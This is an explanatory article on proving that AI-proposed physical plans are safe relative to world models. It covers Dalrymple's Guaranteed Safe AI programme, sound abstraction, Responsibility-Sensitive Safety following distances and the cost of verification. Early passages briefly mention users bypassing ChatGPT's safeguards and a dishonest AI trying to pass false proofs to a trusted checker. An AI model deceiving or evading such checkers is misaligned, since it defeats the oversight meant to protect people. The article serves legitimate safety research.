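# Formal verification of AI-proposed plans: how precise must a world model be to check physical safety?

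## What does it mean to verify a plan against a world model?

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written requirement. Computer scientists began developing it for programs in the 1960s, and engineers have since applied it to operating-system kernels, aircraft controllers and parts of self-driving cars. Some AI safety researchers now want to extend it to plans. An AI system would propose a plan, a separate checker would try to prove that carrying it out will not physically harm anyone, and the plan would go ahead only if the proof succeeded. The proof would apply to a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world changes in response to actions. It would hold for a real kitchen or power station only as far as the model fits that place, and researchers disagree about how close the fit has to be.

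### Testing and proof

Developers mostly look for software faults by testing. In his lecture *The Humble Programmer* (1972), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra granted that tests can reveal bugs but called them "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". Tests cover only the cases somebody tried, while a proof covers every case that fits its premises, including cases nobody thought of. Hillel Wayne points out an exception in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function accepts only finitely many inputs, testing all of them amounts to a proof. A function of two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, which a laptop can test in moments, but nobody can list every situation a robot might meet in a house.

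The gap matters more for AI than for ordinary software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper also gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. If other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, the estimate may no longer hold, and the test record would not show this. The paper cites civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate later fell below 0.4 percent per decade, which the paper credits to better theory.

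*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, calls for a stronger guarantee, in which a bound on the chance of an unsafe course of events holds for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones. No finite set of trials can establish such a bound by itself.

For some programs, a proof needs little beyond the program. A sorting program must output the same items as its input list, in order. The input and output are both inside the computer, and the proof relates one to the other. Physical safety depends on what happens outside the computer. A robot's controller outputs a command such as "run the left wheel at this speed", and whether that command hurts anyone depends on the floor, the load and where people are standing. Dalrymple and Skalse's paper describes this as the difference between input-output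 and input-outcome relations. Without a world model, a verifier can check only input-output relations.

### A robot, a hot container and a person

Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal has three parts: the world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, written in the world model's variables. The verifier is a procedure that proves, or bounds the probability, that a plan meets the specification relative to the world model. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a robot carries an open pot of hot soup along a corridor, past a person standing near the wall. The plan is to drive straight ahead at half a metre per second for eight seconds, on a line that keeps the pot one metre from the person, and then stop.

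A world model needs a state, which is the group of quantities that describe the situation at one moment, such as the pot's position, its speed and the person's position. The state space is all the combinations of values that these quantities can take. The model also needs dynamics, a rule for how the state changes when the robot acts. In the simplest case, the rule returns one next state, such as the pot being five centimetres further along after a tenth of a second. The paper's formal definition is more general. It defines a world model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a *set of probability distributions* over next states and observations. The function returns distributions because outcomes can depend on chance, and it returns a set of them because sometimes no single distribution can be justified.

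Suppose that the robot's steering keeps the pot within 0.1 metres of the planned line, and that the person may shift by up to 0.4 metres while the robot passes. The reachable set consists of all the states that the system could enter under the plan, given those two uncertainties. Somewhere in it is the worst case, with the pot drifting towards the person and the person leaning towards the pot:

1.0 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.5 metres.

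If the safety specification requires the pot to stay at least 0.3 metres from the person, the verifier accepts the plan because every reachable state meets that requirement. The safety margin, the distance between the plan's predicted behaviour and the nearest unacceptable outcome, is 0.2 metres. The guarantee has a horizon of eight seconds and covers nothing after that.

The line of arithmetic above is a very small certificate, a mathematical object that shows a property holds and is easier to check than to find. Finding one for a realistic system can be extremely hard. Dalrymple would have a powerful AI that nobody needs to trust do the search, and a simple program that people can verify check the result. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that this checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. A faulty or dishonest AI could then waste computing time, but it could not get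 a false proof past the checker. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow weaker results than a full proof, such as a sound upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges on the right bound as the computation runs longer.

The corridor involves more than one kind of uncertainty. The gripper might slip, and if the manufacturer has records of many thousands of carries and found one slip per hundred thousand, the natural way to model this is with a probability. The person's behaviour is harder to model. They may stand still, step back or step out in front of the robot, and the modeller can list these behaviours without saying how likely each one is. This is nondeterminism, and the verifier must check the plan against every behaviour on the list. Modellers often use such a list because they face Knightian uncertainty, where no single probability can be justified. A modeller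 who thinks a bare list discards too much information can instead use a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions for cases where no single one is trusted.

Whether the model uses a single probability or a range can change the verdict for the same robot in the same corridor. Suppose the robot fails to stop in time in one out of every thousand cases in which somebody steps out, and the specification caps the probability of a burn at 1 in 10,000. If the modeller puts the chance of somebody stepping out at 5 percent, the risk is 0.5 in 10,000 and the plan passes. If the modeller knows only that the chance lies between 1 and 20 percent, the verifier has to use the worst value, 20 percent, which gives a risk of 2 in 10,000, and the plan fails.

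The cap of one in ten thousand comes from an example in Dalrymple's thesis, whose specification is subtler than a minimum distance:

P(someone is harmed if the AI acts, and would not have been if it did nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

Harm to a person does not count against the plan if that person would have been hurt even with the robot idle. To evaluate the formula, the verifier has to run the world model twice under the same chance events, once with the robot moving and once with it idle. The model must therefore be accurate about both what the robot does and what happens when it is idle.

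### Missed hazards and conservatism

The state in the corridor model includes the position of the pot but nothing about the soup, as if the pot and its contents were one solid block. If the robot brakes hard at the end of its run, the soup may slop over the rim and burn the person half a metre away, even though the proof contains no error. This is a missed hazard, meaning a harmful outcome that can happen in the world but is absent from the model, so a proof does not rule it out.

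A proof of correctness relates a program to a model. The relation between the model and the world is a separate matter, for which, Smith (1985) wrote in *The Limits of Correctness*, "we have no theory". His example is a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The station's radar signals were reflecting off the risen moon, which its designers had not foreseen. The officers on duty doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York, and no counter-attack followed. Smith argues that proving the system correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

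Smith also gives everyday examples. Some traffic lights change when a buried detector registers metal, and bicycles contain too little metal to trigger it. He once saw a tractor still halfway across an intersection when the cross-traffic got a green light, because the timing assumed faster vehicles. Decades later, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson made the same complaint in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes. She wrote that formal verification can show "only the consistency of two formal models".

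A cautious modeller can guard against surprises by making the model allow more possible outcomes. The model might let the person move in any direction at a brisk 1.5 metres per second, or twelve metres over eight seconds, instead of at most 0.4 metres. The reachable set then includes a person who walks straight into the pot, so the verifier rejects the plan. It also rejects nearly every other plan for moving soup down an occupied corridor, although waiters do this every day without burning anyone. This is conservatism, the rejection of safe plans because the model allows more bad outcomes than the world does. Conservatism can also make people less safe. Dalrymple observes that a safe system achieves little unless it is an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives, and a robot that never delivers the soup will be replaced by an unverified one.

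A missed hazard is harder to notice than excessive conservatism, because the plan is accepted and looks like any other. When a conservative model rejects a plan, an engineer can ask whether the rejection was reasonable. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore lean towards caution. Their definition requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate them. A simpler model that allows at least every behaviour the detailed system can show is a sound abstraction. It cannot miss a hazard that the detailed description contains, but it can miss one that was left out of that description, such as the soup.

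### Two hypotheses that pull apart

The current form of the problem goes back to December 2022, when davidad (David Dalrymple, who later wrote the ARIA thesis) sketched a plan for using very capable AI without trusting it in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The plan aimed to end what he calls the acute risk period, the years in which somebody might build an AI that causes a global catastrophe. Humans and AI systems would together build a world model from scientific knowledge, and a verifier would check AI policies against it before anyone deployed them. davidad listed several hypotheses that must hold for the plan to work, and two of them concern the world model.

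The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis holds that it is feasible to train a world model that "specifies enough critical dynamics accurately enough" for the task. It also requires that a group of humans fully understand the model, in the way people understand existing science. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, 2023) compares such a model to an ultra-realistic video game built on the best scientific models, and counts building one among the most ambitious scientific projects in history.

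The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis is that it could become possible for a verification algorithm to establish high-confidence bounds on how an AI policy performs relative to the world model, using AI heuristics that speed up the checking but cannot affect its correctness. The hypothesis also requires this to become possible soon enough for AI developers to prefer the method.

Making one hypothesis more plausible makes the other less so, because a more detailed model is harder to check. Modeling the soup requires variables for the shape of its surface and perhaps for the temperature of the part that spills. If the original three quantities take a hundred values each, the state space has a million states. Five more such quantities bring it to ten thousand trillion, which makes checking the states one by one far harder. Removing those variables makes checking easy again, but the model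 then misses the hazard. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a more abstract state space can make verification more tractable but predictions less accurate. Smith had made the more general point that models must leave things out to be usable, while actions take place in the world with nothing left out.

The need for people to understand a world model favors the same kind of model as the need to check plans against it. davidad suggests that people can discard any learned knowledge they can't understand and use the rest. He thinks this is likely to work for world models but not for policies, because rules can be simple even when the best strategies are not, as in Go. Whether it works for a corridor depends on what people discard.

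davidad once held a version of Smith's objection himself. He writes in the comments that he used to criticise the computer scientist Stuart Russell's similar proposals on the ground that the map is not the territory, and that he now finds it "plausible to get good enough maps", though probably only with credal sets. Two further arguments appear in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. An AI that could carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. And every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least brings into the open. The second argument seems right, but it does not tell anyone how detailed the model should be. The first supports only half of what davidad needs. An AI's predictions could be excellent while the machinery behind them remained far too large for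 a human to understand or a verifier to check.

davidad also expected that if any of his hypotheses failed, the failure would come to light before deployment and the project would be a flop instead of a catastrophe. For model-checking this is convincing, because a checker that runs out of time produces no certificate. It is less so for scientific sufficiency. A world model with a missing phenomenon can produce certificates quickly and in large numbers.

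*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for learned world models that are "not only predictive but also formally analyzable". An agent would refine its predictions while building a simpler symbolic model for the verifier. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors can also enter through observation, memory, planning, execution and later updates.

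### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world model from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would give if somebody succeeded in building it.

| Level | World model | Applied to the soup robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation | A robot trained on many hours of careful carrying |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts what the corridor camera will show next |
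| 2 | A machine-learned generative model of probabilistic causal models, which people can test against human-made ones | Learned causal accounts of spilling, compared with textbook fluid mechanics |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations for braking, sloshing and walking that engineers have reviewed |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | A rule for sloshing, with a proof that it allows everything the laws of physics allow |
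| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | A cap on the commanded wheel speed that holds whatever is in the corridor |

The scale ranks levels by how much safety they offer, without accounting for how difficult each level is to reach. Its top level requires a specification that holds in every possible world, so the specification cannot depend on how any particular world behaves. That suits claims about what the controller commands much better than claims about whether somebody gets burned. For physical harm, Level 4 is therefore the highest level achievable in practice.

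Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that one system can combine strong models of engineered parts, such as sensors, with weaker models of human behaviour. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. In the corridor example, the system would use a rigorous model of the wheels and a rougher one of the person, and the claim that nobody gets burned would depend on both models.

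They also suggest that large language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, which might reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4 depending on how thoroughly people audit them. Auditing is likely to be the slow part. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the ARIA thesis (May 2026), Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. For the soup robot, an engineer auditing the model would need to notice that the soup is missing from the list of state variables.

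## When is a coarse model enough to certify an action as safe?

The corridor model in the soup example allowed for up to 0.4 metres of movement by the person, without predicting what they would do, and the verifier checked the whole range. Safety proofs often need only a model that includes every harmful thing that could happen, even if it is very vague about what will happen. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a world model need not predict every property of the world, and that its predictions need not be precise.

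A model that is accurate on average can still lead a verifier to approve an unsafe plan. Suppose the robot's steering normally keeps the pot within a centimetre of its line, but a worn door sill occasionally throws it off by 25 centimetres. A model that always predicts one centimetre of drift will be right nearly every time. A verifier using it would approve a plan that passes 0.75 metres from the person, because 0.75 − 0.01 − 0.4 leaves 0.34 metres and the specification asks for 0.3. If a wheel catches the sill, the real distance could shrink to 0.1 metres. A cruder model, in which the pot may be anywhere within 25 centimetres of its line, gives a poor forecast on almost every run, but it leads the verifier to reject that plan and correctly accept the one that passes at a metre. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff,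 2026) makes the general point that engineers usually fit models to minimise the average prediction error, and a small average error puts no limit on how far the real system can stray.

### Why safety in a coarse model carries over

To state exactly what makes an abstraction sound, write F(x, u) for the set of states that the real system might enter next if it is in state x and takes action u. Let α be a translation that replaces each real state x with a coarser description α(x), for instance by keeping the pot's position to the nearest ten centimetres and dropping everything else. The coarse model has its own rule G, which lists the coarse states that may follow. The model is a sound abstraction if, for every x and u,

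α(F(x, u)) ⊆ G(α(x), u).

The left side of the formula contains the coarse descriptions of where the real system ends up after it moves. The right side contains the results the model predicts from a coarse description of the starting point. The formula requires everything on the left to appear on the right, which may contain more. Dalrymple and colleagues define the idea more generally, with dynamics f and g that return probability distributions and a translation a that may match one real state with several coarse ones. Their condition is f;a ≼ a;g, where the semicolon means "followed by". Computer scientists also say that the coarse model simulates the detailed one.

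The specification needs translating too. A coarse state must count as unacceptable if any of the real states it stands for is harmful. With that in place, the proof that safety carries over takes a few lines:

1. Suppose the verifier has shown that a plan with actions u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, starting from α(x₀), never takes the coarse model into an unacceptable state.
2. Let the real system carry out the plan and pass through the states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. Each state xₖ₊₁ belongs to F(xₖ, uₖ), so its description α(xₖ₊₁) belongs to G(α(xₖ), uₖ).
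3. The descriptions α(x₀), α(x₁), α(x₂) and so on are therefore a course of events that the coarse model allows, and the verifier has already checked it.
4. If some xₖ were harmful, α(xₖ) would be unacceptable, which contradicts what the verifier showed. So no xₖ is harmful.

The argument holds no matter how much detail α discards. *Abstraction of Elementary Hybrid Systems by Variable Transformation* (2014) proves the same result for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. It applies the result by replacing terms in the equations, such as sines and exponentials, with new variables, so that tools built for polynomials can check the simpler system and the verdict holds for the original.

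The soup example shows that the specification matters as much as the dynamics. A detailed model includes the liquid, while a coarse one tracks only the pot. The coarse model may describe the pot's movement soundly, but its state "pot half a metre from the person" covers both calm soup and soup in mid-air, so the modeller has to count that state as unacceptable. If the modeller keeps the old limit of 0.3 metres, the check can pass a plan that burns someone.

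### A following distance with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules, is the best-known attempt to certify everyday physical behaviour with a coarse model. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They estimated that road tests would take about thirty billion miles of driving to show that a self-driving car causes at most one death per billion hours, and that any change to the planning software would restart the count.

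Their simplest rule says how far one car must stay behind another on a single lane. The rear car travels at speed v and the front car at speed w. In the worst case the model allows, the front car suddenly brakes at B, the hardest braking assumed possible. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react and spends it accelerating at the maximum rate a. It then brakes at b, the weakest braking it is sure to achieve. The minimum gap is

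d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B,

or zero if this comes out negative. The rear car travels vρ + ½aρ² before its brakes come on and (v + aρ)²/2b while it brakes. The front car needs w²/2B to stop, and the rear car can use that stretch of road as well.

The formula compares only the points where the cars stop, so the proof must show that they cannot touch earlier. It assumes that b is smaller than B. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car slows down faster, and the gap shrinks until both stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. The rule also requires the rear car to brake at b or harder, after its response time, whenever the gap falls below d, until the gap is safe again. Induction over successive episodes of this kind then shows that the rear car never hits the front one, however long the drive lasts. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive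 Safety*, points out that such a rule is practical because it reduces a question about the future to a condition on present positions and speeds, which a computer can check at once.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) proves the rule with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. The model lets the lead car pick any acceleration within its limits at any moment, so it covers braking for any reason without a theory of how drivers behave. The rear car can also choose freely while the gap is safe, so the proof covers any control software that follows the rule. Strauss and Mitsch used this to derive specific controllers and compile them to Python with the safety proof intact.

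### What happens when the braking figure is wrong

Let both cars travel at 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres per hour, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 3 m/s² and front braking of up to 8 m/s². If the rear car is sure to brake at 4 m/s², the required gap is

15 + 0.4 + 124 − 56.3 ≈ 83 metres.

Other values of b give very different answers.

| Braking the rear car is sure to achieve | Required gap | Gap in seconds |
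|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 42 m | 1.4 |
| 4 m/s² | 83 m | 2.8 |
| 1.5 m/s² | 290 m | 9.7 |

Suppose an engineer enters a braking rate of 6 m/s², but on a wet day the car manages only 4 m/s². The car stays 42 metres behind the one in front, as the rule requires. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car responds as the model allows, the front car stops after 56 metres and the rear car hits it at about 18 m/s (65 km/h). The theorem is still true, and a proof checker would still accept it, because it concerns cars that brake at 6 m/s².

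A cautious engineer could enter 1.5 all year round to allow for snow, but the car would then need 290 metres of empty road ahead of it. That is unrealistic, because other drivers would keep pulling into the gap and the car would have to drop back each time. *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* (2024), from the German insurers' accident research unit (UDV), uses drone recordings of German motorways. In the left lane of two-lane sections, more than 60 percent of vehicles followed the one ahead at less than two seconds, which is 60 metres at this speed. Even the 83-metre gap is wider than most drivers in that lane leave.

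The front car's braking poses the same dilemma. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B, and that the rear car cannot know the true value. Setting B to infinity would remove the risk, but it would treat every car ahead as stationary and, in this example, increase the gap from 83 to 139 metres. They want regulators to choose reasonable values. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, written for a software library that implements RSS, starts from 4 and 8 m/s², a rule of thumb in German driving schools, but notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12. The required gap behind a car braking that hard is 102 metres, so a follower who keeps 83 could still crash.

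### Assumptions behind the driving rule

The fullest published criticism comes from Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, a study that Intel supported. They accept the formula for common situations but question whether anybody can supply its inputs. The braking a car can guarantee varies with conditions. Brakes weaken when they overheat or when puddles wet them, and tyres that are holding the car in a bend have less grip left for stopping. The front car may stop in a cleared wheel track while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice. On a downhill grade of one in ten, with a friction coefficient of 0.1, gravity cancels the entire braking force and no gap is large enough. The front car's deceleration also has no firm upper limit, since a boulder that falls onto the road can stop it faster than any brakes.

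Koopman and colleagues also found collisions that the formula does not catch. The proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, which Hasuo calls a crucial assumption, but the rear car may well brake harder. Suppose a lorry can brake at no more than 3 m/s² and the car behind it brakes at 8 m/s², with the other values as before. The formula gives a negative number, so the required gap is zero. But the car gains 0.75 metres on the lorry during the response time and another 0.9 metres before their speeds match, so it needs a gap of 1.65 metres. With a smaller gap it hits the lorry, even though its calculated stopping point is well short of the lorry's. Koopman and colleagues supply a correction, which is easy to add once somebody has noticed the problem.

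Uncertain inputs are harder to fix. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap at 25 metres per second for a range of braking abilities and got results from 1.4 to 727 metres. They conclude that nobody would want to use a car designed for a single worst case across all roads. They propose dividing driving conditions into narrow classes and proving a separate gap for each. Those proofs would not show that the car has correctly recognised which class it is in.

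Some of the omissions are deliberate. Hasuo gives the example of a comet that hits the front car and stops it instantly, a physically possible event that the rule ignores. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show a car boxed in on a motorway, where nothing it does can prevent its neighbours from hitting it, and remark that the only way to rule this out is to stay in the parking lot. They aim to guarantee that the car will never cause an accident. Their model is thus a sound abstraction of traffic in which everyone else keeps within assumed limits, which excludes some physically possible events. Never causing an accident may be the right standard for deciding who pays after a crash, but it is a weaker safety specification than it looks, because a plan can satisfy it and still lead to deaths.

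### Getting a bound from measurements

Engineers can get a trustworthy figure for braking by measuring it. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) recorded eight braking runs on a test bench with one brake disk and pad, at various temperatures and sometimes with a wet or corroded disk. Ordinary models fitted to each run separately had clearly different parameters, so the team kept one simple physical model and widened its uncertainty until the predicted range enclosed six of the runs. The range also enclosed the two held-back runs, but both used a dry disk, which made the test easier than it might have been.

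If the engineer fits p parameters to n recordings, the method guarantees that the expected probability of the range enclosing a new run is at least 1 − p/(n + 1). With ten parameters, reaching 99.9 percent takes about ten thousand recordings. The guarantee also requires the new run to come from the same mix of conditions as the old ones, and Lützow and colleagues say that eight runs are far too few for it to be useful. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), safety carries over from the model to the real system if the model's reachable set encloses the real one, but measurements can confirm that enclosure only for the samples taken. The theorem about following distances assumes that b is certain, but any value of b estimated from data holds only with some probability.

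### How much error a plan can absorb

For both the soup robot and the following car, the model's error must be smaller than the plan's safety margin. Let ε be the greatest distance, at any moment of the plan, between the real state and the nearest state that the model allows at that moment. If every state in the model's reachable set is more than ε from any unacceptable state, then no real state can be unacceptable, because each real state lies within ε of a state in that set. *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (2016) proves a version of this for pairs of systems that match each other to within ε. *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (2010) gets the same protection by shrinking the safe region by ε before designing a controller for the simpler model.

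This protection enlarges every region the system must avoid by the model's worst error and shrinks every region the system must reach. If the error is large, the altered specification can become so strict that a controller can provably meet it in hardly any environment, as *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers* (2019) describes.

The precision a model needs therefore depends on the action. The soup robot's original plan had a margin of 0.2 metres, so it could absorb a further 15 centimetres of error in the pot's predicted position. The same model would be too imprecise to certify setting the pot down on a shelf with five centimetres to spare. The following car in the example had no margin, because the formula gives the smallest gap that works, so any overestimate of the brakes can cause a crash. If the car keeps a gap of 100 metres instead, the model only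 has to establish that the brakes achieve 3.6 m/s² or better. It doesn't matter whether the true figure is 4 or 7, because underestimating the brakes is safe.

Speed matters even more than distance. At 10 metres per second, the very pessimistic braking figure of 1.5 m/s² requires a gap of only 43 metres, about the same as the optimistic figure of 6 m/s² requires at 30 metres per second. A slower car can therefore operate safely with a much poorer model of its brakes. The required gap is also more sensitive to braking on slippery roads. At 30 metres per second, lowering b from 6 to 5 m/s² adds 17 metres to the gap, while lowering it from 2 to 1 adds 248. Precise knowledge of friction therefore matters most on slippery roads, although it is probably also hardest to get there.

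A single ε for all situations wastes some of this flexibility. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, estimate an error bound that varies with the state and the action, and then design a controller that tolerates errors within that bound. They measured the difference between a simple model and a detailed simulator for a small wheeled robot and a pendulum. The resulting guarantee holds with high confidence for the simulator, but it doesn't cover differences between the simulator and the real world.

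How closely a model must match the system also depends on the type of specification. Lützow and colleagues compare several levels of conformance between the two. Under reachset conformance, everything the system could do at a given moment lies in the model's reachable set for that moment. This is enough for requirements such as "the pot never comes within 0.3 metres of the person". A requirement that links different moments needs trace conformance, in which the model can reproduce every complete sequence of the system's outputs. Simulation conformance also requires the internal states to match, and engineers need to measure those states to establish it.

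A variation on their pendulum example shows how the weaker kind can fail. Suppose that a real pendulum, read twice, always changes sides between the readings, while its model always stays on the side where it began. Either may begin on the left or the right, so at each reading the possible positions are the same for both, and the reachable sets match. A proof that the model never swings past a certain angle at either reading therefore also holds for the real pendulum. But a proof that the model never changes sides does not carry over, and relying on it could injure someone whose finger is in the middle.

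davidad's favourable case for coarse models is a limit on sound. A person who knows nothing about music can be confident that it will not damage their hearing, he suggests, as long as the sound pressure stays below 80 decibels. The world model needs only the loudest sound that the speaker can produce and the way sound fades with distance. If the predicted level at the ear is 55 decibels, the model can be wrong by 20 and the listener is still safe. At 79 decibels it has to be right to within one.

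The example works well because music can damage hearing only through sound pressure, a single quantity that an instrument can measure. Rear-end collisions likewise require the gap between vehicles to reach zero, but keeping the gap open depends on brakes, tyres, weather and another driver. The sound limit also protects only hearing. Checking decibels would not detect that the speaker could fall off its shelf onto the listener.

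## How fast does the cost of checking grow as the model gets more detailed?

The state counts for the soup robot came from laying a grid over the state space, the most direct way to check a model with continuous variables. The verifier divides each variable's range into 100 intervals, and every combination of intervals forms a cell. For each cell, it works out which cells the system could enter next. If every real movement has a matching move between cells, the grid is a sound abstraction, and a program can search all the paths through it.

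If each variable is divided into 100 intervals, six variables give 10¹² cells and twelve give 10²⁴. A computer that checked a billion cells per second would finish the six-variable grid in 17 minutes, but the twelve-variable grid would take about 32 million years. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion. Even a small drone needs twelve variables: three coordinates for its position, three angles for its orientation, and the speed at which each of these six is changing.

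### How fine the grid has to be

The figure of 100 intervals was arbitrary. For systems that involve chance, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2013), in *Adaptive and Sequential Gridding Procedures for the Abstraction and the Verification*, give a formula for how fine the cells must be. They consider a system that moves in steps, partly at random, and ask how likely it is to stay inside a safe region for N steps. Their method picks one representative point in each cell and treats every other point in the cell as if it were that one. This turns the system into a Markov chain, a finite list of states with a fixed probability of moving from each to each. The probability of staying safe in the chain differs from the true one by at most

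N · h · V · δ.

Replacing a point with its cell's representative changes the answer by at most h · V · δ in one step, so the error over N steps is at most N · h · V · δ. Here h limits how much the probability density of the next state can change when the present state shifts by one unit, V is the volume of the safe region, and δ is the greatest distance between two points in the largest cell.

For a box with sides of length 1, a sensitivity of 1, a plan of 100 steps and an allowed total error of 0.01, δ can be at most 0.01/100, or 10⁻⁴. Because δ measures the diagonal of a cell, the sides of each cell must be shorter than δ. Filling the box then takes about 5 × 10¹² cells in three dimensions and about 2 × 10²⁶ in six.

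Greater accuracy and longer horizons also add more cells in models with more variables. Doubling the number of steps, or halving the permitted error, multiplies the number of cells by 8 in three dimensions and by 64 in six. Dalrymple's example specification caps the probability of harm at 1 in 10,000, and an error of 0.01 is 100 times that cap. Reducing the error to 1 in 10,000 multiplies the number of cells in the three-dimensional grid by a million.

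A sensitivity of 1 is also generous. Suppose a robot moves along a one-metre track, and its position after each step has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one centimetre. The steepest part of the bell curve gives a sensitivity of about 2,400, so this one-dimensional grid needs 24 million cells instead of 10,000. If the robot is ten times more precise, the curve is steeper and the grid needs 2.4 billion cells. The formula does not apply to a model with no randomness, because the next state has no probability density. *FAUST²* (Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate, 2014), a paper on software that implements the method, lists such models among the planned extensions.

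The formula gives an upper bound on the error, and the true error may be much smaller. It also uses the highest sensitivity anywhere in the region, although most systems are highly sensitive only in some places. The software can therefore start with a coarse grid, calculate the error for each cell, and keep splitting the cells with the largest errors until the total error is acceptable. *StocHy* (2019) offers a similar procedure for models that give each probability as a range. The resulting grids have fewer cells but usually take longer to construct. If the sensitivity is about the same everywhere, splitting selectively helps little.

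The model can also be stored more compactly when each variable depends directly on only a few others. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes* (2015) replaces the single table of transitions with a small table for each variable. If each of twelve variables has 100 intervals and depends on three variables, the twelve tables together hold about a billion entries, which is few enough to store. Calculating the probability of an accident may still require combining the tables, and the result can be large again.

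### What no algorithm can decide

For some models, more computing power would not help. A hybrid automaton is a formal model of a system that combines continuous change with discrete switching, such as a heater that a thermostat turns on at 18 degrees and off at 22. In *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every hybrid automaton, whether it can ever enter an unsafe state. This reachability problem is undecidable even for automata whose only variables are clocks that all run at the same speed and one stopwatch that can pause.

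Mitra's *Reachability analysis* outlines the proof for a related class of automata. It uses machines with two counters, each holding a whole number. Such a machine can add one to a counter, subtract one or test for zero, which is enough to run any computer program. A hybrid automaton can imitate it by storing each number as the exact value of a continuous variable, such as ½ for one, ¼ for two and ⅛ for three. If the state "the program has stopped" counts as unsafe, a perfect reachability checker could determine, for any program, whether it ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

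The imitation depends on unlimited precision. To store the number 50, the variable has to hold a value of about 10⁻¹⁵, and a disturbance of that size would destroy it. Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke used this fact in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (2012) by giving the checker a small tolerance δ (unrelated to the diameter of a cell). If the time horizon, the range of the variables and the number of switches are all bounded, an algorithm can always establish either that the system is safe or that perturbing its equations by up to δ could make it unsafe. The tool dReach applies this idea to hybrid systems.

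A verdict of "safe" is exact, but the other verdict may be a false alarm about a plan whose safety margin is smaller than the tolerance δ. Such false alarms matter little for physical plans, since nobody should rely on a plan that a tiny disturbance makes dangerous. The guarantee holds only over a limited time horizon. Although the problem is decidable, every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case when the model contains differential equations.

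### Following whole sets of states

A verifier can avoid the grid by calculating with whole sets of states. This works best for affine models, in which the rate of change of each variable is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant:

dx/dt = Ax + b.

After a change of variables that absorbs b, multiplying any starting state by the same matrix, e^(At), gives its state at time t. This turns a box of starting states into a skewed box, which the verifier can calculate without listing the points inside.

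For a model with a million variables, that matrix has 10¹² entries and takes up eight terabytes. Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, observed that a safety check rarely needs all of it. If only i quantities are uncertain at the start and the specification concerns o quantities, the check needs i × o numbers at each time step. They compute these numbers by running simulations, as many as the smaller of i and o. The method took 3.8 seconds on a circuit model with 10,923 variables that had previously taken about 24 hours.

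The paper's largest example models a block of material with a warm region at one edge. The model has 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 points, each with its own temperature. Checking how hot the centre could get took about 30 hours on a rented computer with 40 processor cores. Coarser versions of the same example show how much the extra detail changed the answer.

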